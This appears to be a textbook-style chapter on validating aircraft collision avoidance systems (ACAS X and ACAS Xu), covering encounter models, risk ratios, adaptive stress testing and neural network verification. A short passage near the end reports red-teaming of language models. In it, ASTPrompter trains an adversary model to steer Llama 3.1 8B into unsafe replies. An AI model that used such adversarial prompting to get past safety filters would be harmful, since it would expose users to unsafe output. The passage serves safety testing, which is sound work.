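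The chapter lists several responses to a failure that matters. Designers can add stronger manoeuvres to the set of advisories, or lower the penalty for changing advisories and accept more changes. They can raise the acceleration limit, though this helps only if the real aircraft can respond faster. If the policy's error comes from a coarse grid, a finer one may remove it, but it requires more computation. If none of this makes the policy safe enough, they may have to decide not to deploy it.

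## ACAS X: collision risk estimated from models of air traffic

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a full-scale system related to the textbook policy, and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the textbook, helped design it. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009 as a replacement for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry.

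### From rules to a table of costs

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and issues an advisory if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small. To choose the advisory, it assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough. Many other rules deal with sensor noise and with strengthening or reversing an advisory. The effects of changing one rule can be hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a small number of changes for TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate.

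ACAS X looks up its advisories in a table of expected costs. The state has five parts: the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A near collision has a large cost, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. Dynamic programming fills in the table, as in the textbook example. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the problem has up to 10 million states and takes about 10 minutes to solve on a desktop computer.

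In flight, sensor errors leave the exact state uncertain. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages the table's costs over them:

expected cost of a = Σ P(s | measurements) C(s, a)

Here C(s, a) is the table's cost for advisory a in state s. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost, which may be no advisory.

This table is hard to validate for the same reason learned policies are, although it wasn't produced by training a neural network. An optimiser chose its millions of entries by minimising penalties in a model, so no engineer wrote the individual decisions, and an error in the model can become an error in the policy. Researchers later compressed one version of the table into a neural network. The validation of ACAS X combined millions of simulated encounters with replayed radar data, flight tests and a separate European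 study, and it is probably the fullest precedent for validating a learned policy.

### Building encounters from radar tracks

The nominal model for these tests is an encounter model, which gives the probabilities of the different ways two aircraft can behave when they come close. Real near collisions are too rare to supply enough test cases. The US model was built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes, engineers build such a model by finding the encounters in the tracks, extracting variables such as altitude and speed, and fitting two Bayesian networks to those variables.

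A Bayesian network writes the joint probability of many variables as a product, in which each variable depends on only a few others, called its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The air traffic model uses two networks to preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. One network gives the distribution of the initial state, and the other gives the probability of each change from one time step to the next. To sample an encounter, the computer draws an initial state from the first network and then uses the second to advance it step by step. The simulator adds the collision avoidance system, its sensors and a model of how the pilot responds.

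When air traffic controllers are in contact with the aircraft, their instructions make the two paths depend on each other, so a correlated model generates both paths together. For aircraft flying by sight without a controller's intervention, an uncorrelated model generates each path separately.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, built its own model from over 12 million flight hours of radar data, as described in its *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022). ACAS Xa is the version that replaces TCAS on large aircraft. Some pilots in the recordings were responding to TCAS advisories, so a model fitted to the raw tracks would contain the manoeuvres under test. EUROCONTROL therefore removed the effect of an advisory wherever the recordings showed one.

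In its safety tests, EUROCONTROL also set the horizontal miss distance below 500 feet in every encounter. Both systems give only vertical advisories, which rarely change the horizontal miss distance, so wider encounters would almost never end in a near collision. This restriction works like an importance sampling proposal that leaves out harmless trajectories. The simulations covered the equivalent of about thirty billion flight hours, or about 400 years of worldwide jet traffic at the present rate. However, all the simulated encounters came from a model fitted to only 22,876 recorded encounters.

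### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

The failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This definition lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be actual collisions.

The internationally accepted safety measure is the risk ratio:

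risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

In millions of encounters from the US model, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X. They separated unresolved near collisions, which happen with or without the system, from induced ones, which its advisories cause. Induced near collisions contributed 0.81 percentage points of the ACAS X figure, more than half of the remaining risk.

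The risk ratio also depends on the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond.

### The comparison with TCAS

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results that the FAA presented to RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics. The table gives the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter. LLCEM is the US encounter model.

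| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 54% |

The results have no error margins, but the number of encounters is enough to work them out, provided that every encounter counted equally. On the LLCEM set, the probabilities correspond to about 1,298 near collisions with TCAS and 1,039 with ACAS X. If the two counts k₁ and k₂ are independent, the ratio of the probabilities has a relative error of

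√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂) ≈ 4.2 per cent

The 95 per cent interval for the reduction is then about 13 to 26 per cent. It is 15 to 18 per cent for SAVAL, with about 32,800 and 27,300 near collisions, and 52 to 57 per cent for SA01.

The margin is usually narrower if both systems face the same encounters, as in the tests by Holland and colleagues, because encounters in which both fail don't affect the difference. If TCAS alone fails in u encounters and ACAS X alone fails in v, the difference is u − v, with a standard error of about √(u + v). On the LLCEM set the difference is 259. The standard error is about 16 if ACAS X fails only where TCAS also fails, and 48 if they never fail in the same encounter, so the difference is more than five standard errors in either case.

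A smaller test could have missed the difference between TCAS and ACAS X. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the US encounter model, tested TCAS 7.1 on 500,000 encounters. At the LLCEM probabilities, that many encounters would produce about 109 near collisions with TCAS and 87 with ACAS X, a difference of 22 with a standard error of up to 14.

ACAS X achieved this reduction while issuing fewer advisories. In simulations of 293,101 recorded encounters, alerts, counted by aircraft, fell 52 per cent, from 252,656 to 121,267. Reversals, in which the system advises one direction and then the other, fell 46 per cent, from 1,029 to 556. Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude fell by about half.

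These recordings may favour ACAS X because they come from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts, so encounters in which only ACAS X would issue an advisory are largely missing. EUROCONTROL avoided this problem by including radar encounters for which either system issued an advisory in simulation. It still found about 60 per cent fewer advisories with ACAS X.

### Why the improvement ranges from 17 to 54 per cent

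Sampling error could explain the gap between 17 and 20 per cent, but not the gap between those figures and 54 per cent. The overall reduction is a weighted average:

overall reduction = Σ sᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the reduction for encounters of type i, and sᵢ is the share of TCAS's near collisions that come from that type. Suppose ACAS X reduces near collisions by 10 per cent in ordinary encounters and by 60 per cent in a type that TCAS handles badly. If that type accounts for 15 per cent of TCAS's near collisions, the overall reduction is 17.5 per cent. If it accounts for 90 per cent, the reduction is 55 per cent, although neither system has changed.

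SA01 is probably a set of this kind. TCAS has a near collision in about 4 per cent of SA01 encounters, nearly 190 times the LLCEM rate. Katz and colleagues list a 2005 European encounter model "focused on issue SA01a", which suggests that engineers designed the set around a known problem. SA01 can show whether ACAS X handles that problem better, but the 54 per cent figure does not estimate the improvement in ordinary traffic.

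Pilot behaviour also changes the result. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS X was 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS when all pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 per cent safer when one pilot did not. A pilot not following an advisory contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS advised one aircraft to climb, but its pilot descended on the controller's instructions and hit an aircraft that was descending as TCAS had advised. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, however, TCAS was slightly more effective than ACAS X in the simulations when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

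The results also differ between reports. Holland and colleagues reported a 59 per cent reduction on the US model in 2013, compared with 20 per cent in the 2018 results. Developers changed the logic between the two, and the test conditions may also have changed. The risk ratio for TCAS alone was 8.96 per cent in the 2012 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues and 3.60 per cent a year later.

### From encounters to flight hours

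All the probabilities in the table are conditional on an encounter. To turn one into a risk per flight hour, a tester has to multiply it by the number of encounters per flight hour, λ:

near collisions per flight hour = λ × P(near collision | encounter)

The encounter rate λ depends heavily on what counts as an encounter. EUROCONTROL's radar data contained about 1.6 million encounters in about 12 million flight hours, a λ of 0.13 per hour. Only 22,876 of them passed the stricter filter for the safety model, which required a horizontal miss distance below half a nautical mile. Counting only these gives a λ of 0.0019 per hour. Multiplying λ by the LLCEM probability for ACAS X gives one near collision in about 43,000 flight hours with the first value and one in about 3 million with the second.

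Neither figure is a real estimate, because the probability comes from American encounters and the rates from European ones. The calculation shows that the encounter rate λ must cover the same kind of encounter as the simulation. λ cancels out of the risk ratio when a tester compares two systems on the same encounters, but the tester needs it to check a requirement such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

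### Errors in the model

In *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki (2010) studied how well the optimisation works when the model is inaccurate. They were concerned that inaccuracies could leave the system with weaknesses when it was in use.

For example, Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a simplified policy optimised for pilots who take exactly five seconds to respond. With less than five seconds left before a potential collision, the policy issues no advisory because the model assumes the pilot can't respond in time, though a real pilot might respond sooner. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) notes that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when their responses vary, and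 extends the method to uncertain responses. The ACAS X model now gives some probability to a wide range of delays.

Omitting a situation from the model can cause similar problems. The model used to optimise an early version of ACAS X did not explicitly include approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together. In tests of these approaches, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The developers later made a separate table, called ACAS Xo, for such operations.

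### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the team tuned the logic nine times over 15 months. After each round, the team compared ACAS X with TCAS, looked for behaviour that pilots would find unacceptable, changed the penalties and reran the optimisation.

The first version had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS but issued nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. By the last round, ACAS X issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

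The first three versions also issued more disruptive climb and descend advisories than TCAS, even though they issued fewer advisories overall. The team added a penalty that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one. The final version issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive advisories than TCAS, but it strengthened its advisories 6 per cent more often because it starts with the mildest one predicted to work.

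The first version would have passed a test based only on the risk ratio. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, but a real pilot who heard ten contradictory instructions might well have ignored them.

Repeated tuning on the same recordings can also overfit the logic to them. EUROCONTROL's study is a partial check on this because it used different radar data and its own implementation of the logic. It is not fully independent, because its encounter model follows the American design.

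### Flight tests and operational use

During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that the results helped to correct and validate the simulation tools, provided pilots' opinions of the advisories and revealed several performance problems. The flights could not establish the collision risk, because the test aircraft had to stay safely separated throughout and the encounters were therefore not random draws from the encounter model. Even if all 279 had been random draws and none had ended in a near collision, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1 per cent on the probability of a near collision, some 60 times the simulated probability.

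An operational evaluation then tested the system for nine months on flights across the United States, in unscripted encounters. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn pilots about nearby aircraft before any advisory, and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

EUROCONTROL notes that tests of the advisory logic covered the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but tests of the tracking software covered only tens of thousands. Two recent surveillance-related faults in TCAS equipment took more than 12 months to find and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its working life.

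### How the results entered the standards

The design team regularly presented its safety and alert results to committees of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers all have a say in these committees. Other groups evaluated the system independently, and Lee and colleagues also contributed a search for the most likely near collisions. RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018.

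The standard specifies the advisory logic as computer code, so manufacturers implement the policy that the developers tested. They have more freedom in implementing the tracking, but must show that their version works. The first implementations exposed problems in the standard, and a revision, EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* (2019), corrected them a year later.

An FAA technical standard order sets requirements for the equipment, and each installation then needs airworthiness approval for the type of aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization has added ACAS X to its standards as an alternative to TCAS 7.1. EUROCONTROL concluded in 2022 that ACAS Xa was acceptable for Europe, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed allowing aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1. The proposal does not cover other versions of ACAS X because EASA considers ACAS Xa the only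 one shown to be equivalent to TCAS 7.1 in European airspace.

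## Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X: the most likely near collision

Direct simulation of ACAS X with the US encounter model produced about one near collision per 5,700 encounters. During the system's development, Lee and colleagues used FAA prototypes to search for near collisions. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure from a given starting position. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the program is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances.

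### The adversary's reward

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program that they could run but not inspect. They built a simulator around it, with models of the sensors, the pilots and the aircraft. Every simulated second, the adversary chooses a disturbance x. The simulator returns the probability density of x under the nominal model, a miss distance, and whether a near collision has occurred. Among all runs that end in a near collision, the adversary looks for the one with the highest value of

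p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

Its reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the run ends
- a fixed bonus, which may be zero, if the run ends in a near collision
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point

As in the textbook problem, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product. Unlike the textbook's infinite penalty, the penalty −d varies between harmless runs. A run in which the aircraft miss each other by 200 feet scores better than one in which they miss by two miles, so the adversary can learn from runs that do not fail.

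The penalty d is at least 100 feet in a run without a near collision. If d is measured in feet, a near collision scores higher than any harmless run, even without a bonus, unless its density is more than e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times lower. In practice, the adversary therefore looks first for any near collision and then for a more likely one.

The distance between two aircraft is only a rough guide to danger. Two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same altitude count as a near collision, but they do not if one is 150 feet directly above the other, even though they are closer.

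### Searching through random seeds

A tree search has to return to promising situations and try different continuations. This is difficult with ACAS X because the program keeps internal information that a tester can't read or restore, such as its estimates of the other aircraft's motion.

Lee and colleagues solved the problem of the simulator's hidden state by controlling its random numbers. A computer generates these with a formula, and the starting number, called the seed, determines all the numbers that follow. Every second, the adversary chooses a new seed instead of choosing the disturbance directly. To return to an earlier situation, the program restarts the simulation and replays the same seeds. The list of seeds so far can therefore replace the hidden state in the search.

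The drawback is that seeds have no meaningful order. Seeds 41 and 42 can produce unrelated manoeuvres, so the adversary cannot make a promising disturbance slightly stronger and can only try more seeds.

Monte Carlo tree search decides which ones to try. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, and each branch is a seed. One iteration simulates one complete run:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows branches it has already tried. At each node it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward from that point on in earlier runs through that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there.
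2. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.
3. It completes the run with random seeds, which is the same as drawing disturbances from the nominal model.
4. It updates the averages along the branches it followed, and saves the run if it has the highest total reward so far.

The square root favours seeds that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. But there are so many possible seeds that the program could try a new one at every visit and gather little data on any of them. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new seed only while the number already tried at a node is below kN^α. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows 4 seeds after 10 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

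These settings make the tree wide and shallow. At a node with 100 visits, about one visit in five tries a new seed, so few runs stay in the tree for more than ten of their 50 steps, and random seeds determine the remaining steps. Lee and colleagues expected the best run to come from this random part, so the program saves that run separately. The search converges on the best run as the number of iterations grows without limit, but it isn't guaranteed to find that run within 2,000 iterations.

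### Eighteen near collisions from 100 starts

Lee and colleagues sampled 100 starting positions for two aircraft from the US encounter model and ran 2,000 iterations from each. Both aircraft had ACAS X. The adversary controlled how the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed. Once a pilot began to follow an advisory, the adversary could no longer control that aircraft's vertical motion, only its turns and speed. The sensors had no noise, and every pilot followed the first advisory perfectly after five seconds and any later change after three. The search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignores an advisory.

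The search found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starts. This 18 per cent is the success rate of the search and is a poor guide to the risk in flight. Direct simulation of a later version gave a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, about a thousand times lower.

In a separate test on a laptop, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and direct sampling the same computing time for each of 100 encounters. Tree search found more near collisions as the time limit increased, while direct sampling found none at any limit. The test did not include importance sampling, which would have been a stronger baseline.

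Lee and colleagues grouped the near collisions by hand. Several depended on an unlucky altitude crossing. In one, ACAS X advised an aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot responded, the aircraft had crossed below the other one and so climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay made the reversal too late to prevent a near collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

In another near collision, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. The turn shortened the time left to react, and ACAS X did not attempt a reversal. Lee and colleagues considered this combination very unlikely in operation.

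Some pilots manoeuvred against the advisory for the whole response delay before complying. This happened partly because pilots in the model continue their own random manoeuvres until the delay ends. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and a near collision usually required a very aggressive manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

In other cases, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues argued that this is even rarer in practice than in the encounter model, because the simulator did not include the effect of traffic alerts on pilots. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against such manoeuvres, but it would then issue more advisories in ordinary traffic.

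These plausibility judgements are based on knowledge of how pilots normally fly. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often each pattern occurs. The judgements are still useful because the search readily exploits any unrealistic behaviour the nominal model allows.

### Three aircraft

Lee and colleagues also placed three aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre and due to meet after about 40 seconds. With 1,000 iterations per start, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starts. Comparing this with the 18 per cent found for two aircraft doesn't show how much a third aircraft changes the risk, because the three-aircraft starts came from an artificial model and the search was half as long.

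The most useful discovery was a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages to decide which one climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. It normally stays level while the others fly around it, but in some runs all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave all three the same vertical rate to follow, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

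The ACAS X developers already knew that coordination in pairs could cause this. They considered it very rare but important, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. In another run, one aircraft had to avoid traffic below and a descending aircraft above at the same time, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any advisory could have resolved the conflict.

### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

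A system can be safer overall than its predecessor and still fail in cases the predecessor would have handled. Differential stress testing searches for these cases by running two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The adversary receives a bonus if the ACAS X aircraft have a near collision and an equal penalty if the TCAS aircraft do. If there is no near collision, its reward increases as the miss distance gets smaller in the ACAS X simulation and larger in the TCAS simulation. The reward also includes the sum of the log densities from both simulations.

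Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starts, with 3,000 iterations each, and kept the ten best runs from every start. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 had a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and those 28 came from only 10 starts.

In one example, the two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the TCAS simulation, TCAS issued no advisory and there was no near collision. In two other examples, TCAS avoided the near collision by issuing its advisories earlier. ACAS X tends to wait longer, which spares pilots many unnecessary advisories but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

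Lee and colleagues then searched for the opposite case and found 39 runs, from 22 starts, in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. In one, the pilots' delayed responses to TCAS's advisories made the aircraft cross in altitude three times. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that TCAS had 39 per cent more near collisions, which agrees with the direct simulations. The number of starts is a better basis for comparison, because runs from the same start are often similar. If both systems were equally easy to make fail, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5 per cent of the time. The search supports the earlier result but adds little evidence about the size of the difference.

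The same seed gives the two simulations the same disturbances only while the aircraft are in the same situation. Once the systems issue different advisories, the pilots' random manoeuvres can differ too, so part of the difference in outcome may be due to chance.

### A density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the near collision after the altitude crossing, and describe it as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. The disturbances are continuous, so any exact sequence has a probability of zero, and a density becomes a probability only when it is integrated over a range of similar sequences. The figure therefore does not mean that such an encounter happens once in 2 × 10¹⁷ flights.

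A density also depends on the units. Suppose it includes the vertical rates of two aircraft in each of 36 seconds, or 72 values. Changing the unit from feet per minute to feet per second multiplies the density by 60 for each value, or by about 10¹²⁸ in total, although the encounter is the same.

The factor is the same for two runs of equal length, so their densities can still be compared, but it differs between a near collision at 36 seconds and one at 48 seconds. The differential search found one ACAS X near collision with a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. If this density were the probability of that encounter, it would exceed the total near-collision probability, which direct simulation estimated at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the same version.

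### The most likely failure and the total risk

If the search finds no near collision from a given start, there may be none, or the search may have missed it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge for the other 82 starts. The rule of three does not apply to these starts, because the runs in a tree search depend on one another and do not follow the nominal model. For 2,000 independent runs under that model without a failure, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the failure probability from that start.

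Even a search that always found the most likely failure would leave the total probability of failure unknown. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of every other failure. That bound applies to each failing trajectory separately, but not to their sum. If policy A has a single failing trajectory with probability 10⁻⁹, and policy B has a million with probability 10⁻¹⁰ each, B's total failure probability is 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times A's.

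The total probability of failure is at most the probability of the most likely failure multiplied by the number of trajectories that could fail. That number is usually far too large for the bound to be useful. In the textbook encounter, three possible disturbances per second give about 3.5 billion sequences over 20 seconds. If the most likely failure had a probability of one in a billion, the bound would be 3.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

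If a policy had all of A's and B's failing trajectories, removing the most likely one would reduce the total risk by 0.001 per cent. Fixing a flaw that many trajectories share, as they probably do the coordination problem, would reduce it much more. Engineers therefore need to find out why a trajectory fails and how many similar ones there are.

A known failure can also help estimate the total probability of failure. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* explains that the most likely failures can guide the choice of proposal distribution. Knowing roughly where these failures are is often enough, because the random samples also cover nearby failures. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use one method to search for failures, compute the most likely one and separately estimate the failure probability by importance sampling. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box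 safety validation*, approximates the whole distribution of failures.

### Driving systems and language models

Testers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other systems, including ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). In a driving example from Koren and colleagues, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s is 35 m from a crosswalk as a pedestrian starts to cross. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar failures but not the most likely overall.

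The reward in the ACAS X tests replaces each disturbance's log density with a penalty for its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. This changes which failure counts as most likely. For normally distributed disturbances, the log density falls with the square of the distance, so one disturbance of 10 standard deviations is far less likely than ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation. The simpler penalty treats the two cases as equal. The search may therefore return a collision that depends on one extreme movement when a more likely collision exists.

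*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tests small language models that choose a car's next action from a written description of the traffic. An adversary can remove a sensor reading, add noise, reorder the description or change the instructions, which gives 240 possible prompts for each traffic scene. Its reward is the increase in some undesirable quantity, such as how much the model's answers vary across similar prompts. The reward does not include the likelihood of the changes, so the search is a form of falsification, not a search for the most likely failure.

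Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that searching about 60 of the 240 prompts is an efficient substitute for searching them all. In both the partial and complete searches, the models gave more than two different answers on an average of 43 to 47 per cent of the prompts tried. This supports using a sample, but it is weak evidence for the tree search, because 60 prompts picked at random would be expected to give about the same share as the complete search. If the tree search were good at finding unstable prompts, they should have made up a higher share of the prompts it tried.

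Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, kept the likelihood in the reward. They trained one language model, the adversary, to continue ordinary Reddit conversations in ways that led another model to produce unsafe text. The reward combined an automatic safety filter's scores with the average log-probability that the model under test assigned to the adversary's words. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 39 per cent of the replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4 per cent for the best alternative method and 2.6 per cent for an untrained adversary. Giving unsafe replies more weight in the reward made the adversary's text less likely.

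Hardy and colleagues describe this text as almost as likely as the untrained model's. That is true of each token (a word or part of a word), which was on average about 1.8 times less likely, but the difference multiplies with length, so 20 tokens together are about 160,000 times less likely. The likelihoods are also for text the model itself would write. To estimate how likely real users are to cause unsafe replies, a tester would need a nominal model of their requests.

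## ACAS Xu: proofs about a neural network policy

Sampling and adversarial search can find failures, but neither can show that a policy has none. For a small neural network, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Researchers developed many verification methods on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

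### From one table to 45 networks

The part of ACAS Xu studied here gives one of five turn advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The choice depends on seven variables: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

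*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that a table of costs over these variables takes more than 2 GB, and that there was concern about fitting it into certified avionics. Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Together the networks take less than 3 MB. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

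The networks only approximate the table, and when two scores are close, a small error can change the advisory. Testing the table therefore does not show that the networks are safe. Developers ran 1.5 million simulated encounters with the system, but Guy Katz and colleagues point out that these simulations can't rule out faulty behaviour between the tested inputs.

One remedy is to keep part of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a hybrid that uses the table's entry if the input lies in one of a list of stored boxes, and otherwise runs the network. This can correct the network where it departs from the table, but it doesn't fix flaws in the table itself.

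### Proving a property over a region

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z). This function, called a ReLU, consists of two straight pieces. If a verifier fixes which piece each unit is on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can check the property. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of pieces, or about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers use bounds to avoid checking most of them.

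Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units, and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval bounds give only y ≤ 2. They are too loose because they allow both units to equal 1 at once. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases on the first unit, which also settles the second. If x is at least 0, h₂ is 0 and y equals x. If x is at most 0, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

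A better bound can make the split unnecessary. On this range, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so y ≤ 1 for every x. They are tighter than the interval bounds because they keep the dependence on x.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It combines the input region, the network's weights and the opposite of the property into one set of constraints, and looks for values that satisfy them all. It lets some units violate the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time, splitting on a unit only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10 per cent of the units, tighter bounds often made it unnecessary to split on the rest. Any solution gives an input that violates the property, and if the search rules out every case, the property holds throughout the region.

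Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In a similar situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises clear of conflict (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 and 3 hours |
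| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property poorly described what the designers wanted, and a proof of a badly chosen property would be just as easy to misread.

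### What verifiers handle now

Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it settled the first property in the table. The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties in 186 combinations of property and network, and allowed 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

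The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the properties to be proved cover different ranges of inputs. The task for the largest network is to show that small changes to the pixels of one image do not change its label, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of all possible encounters.

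Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or left out a required counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways of shortening such proofs, partly on the ACAS Xu networks.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

All of these properties concern a single decision. A network that always advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead may still advise the wrong direction, advise the turn too late, or reverse its advice a second later. To prove that the aircraft do not collide, a verifier has to analyze the closed loop of network and aircraft motion, in which each advisory changes the state that determines the next one.

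Reachability analysis starts with the set of all states the encounter could begin in. It finds every advisory the network could give in those states, calculates the set of all states the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets overlaps the collision zone, the system is safe from all of those starting states.

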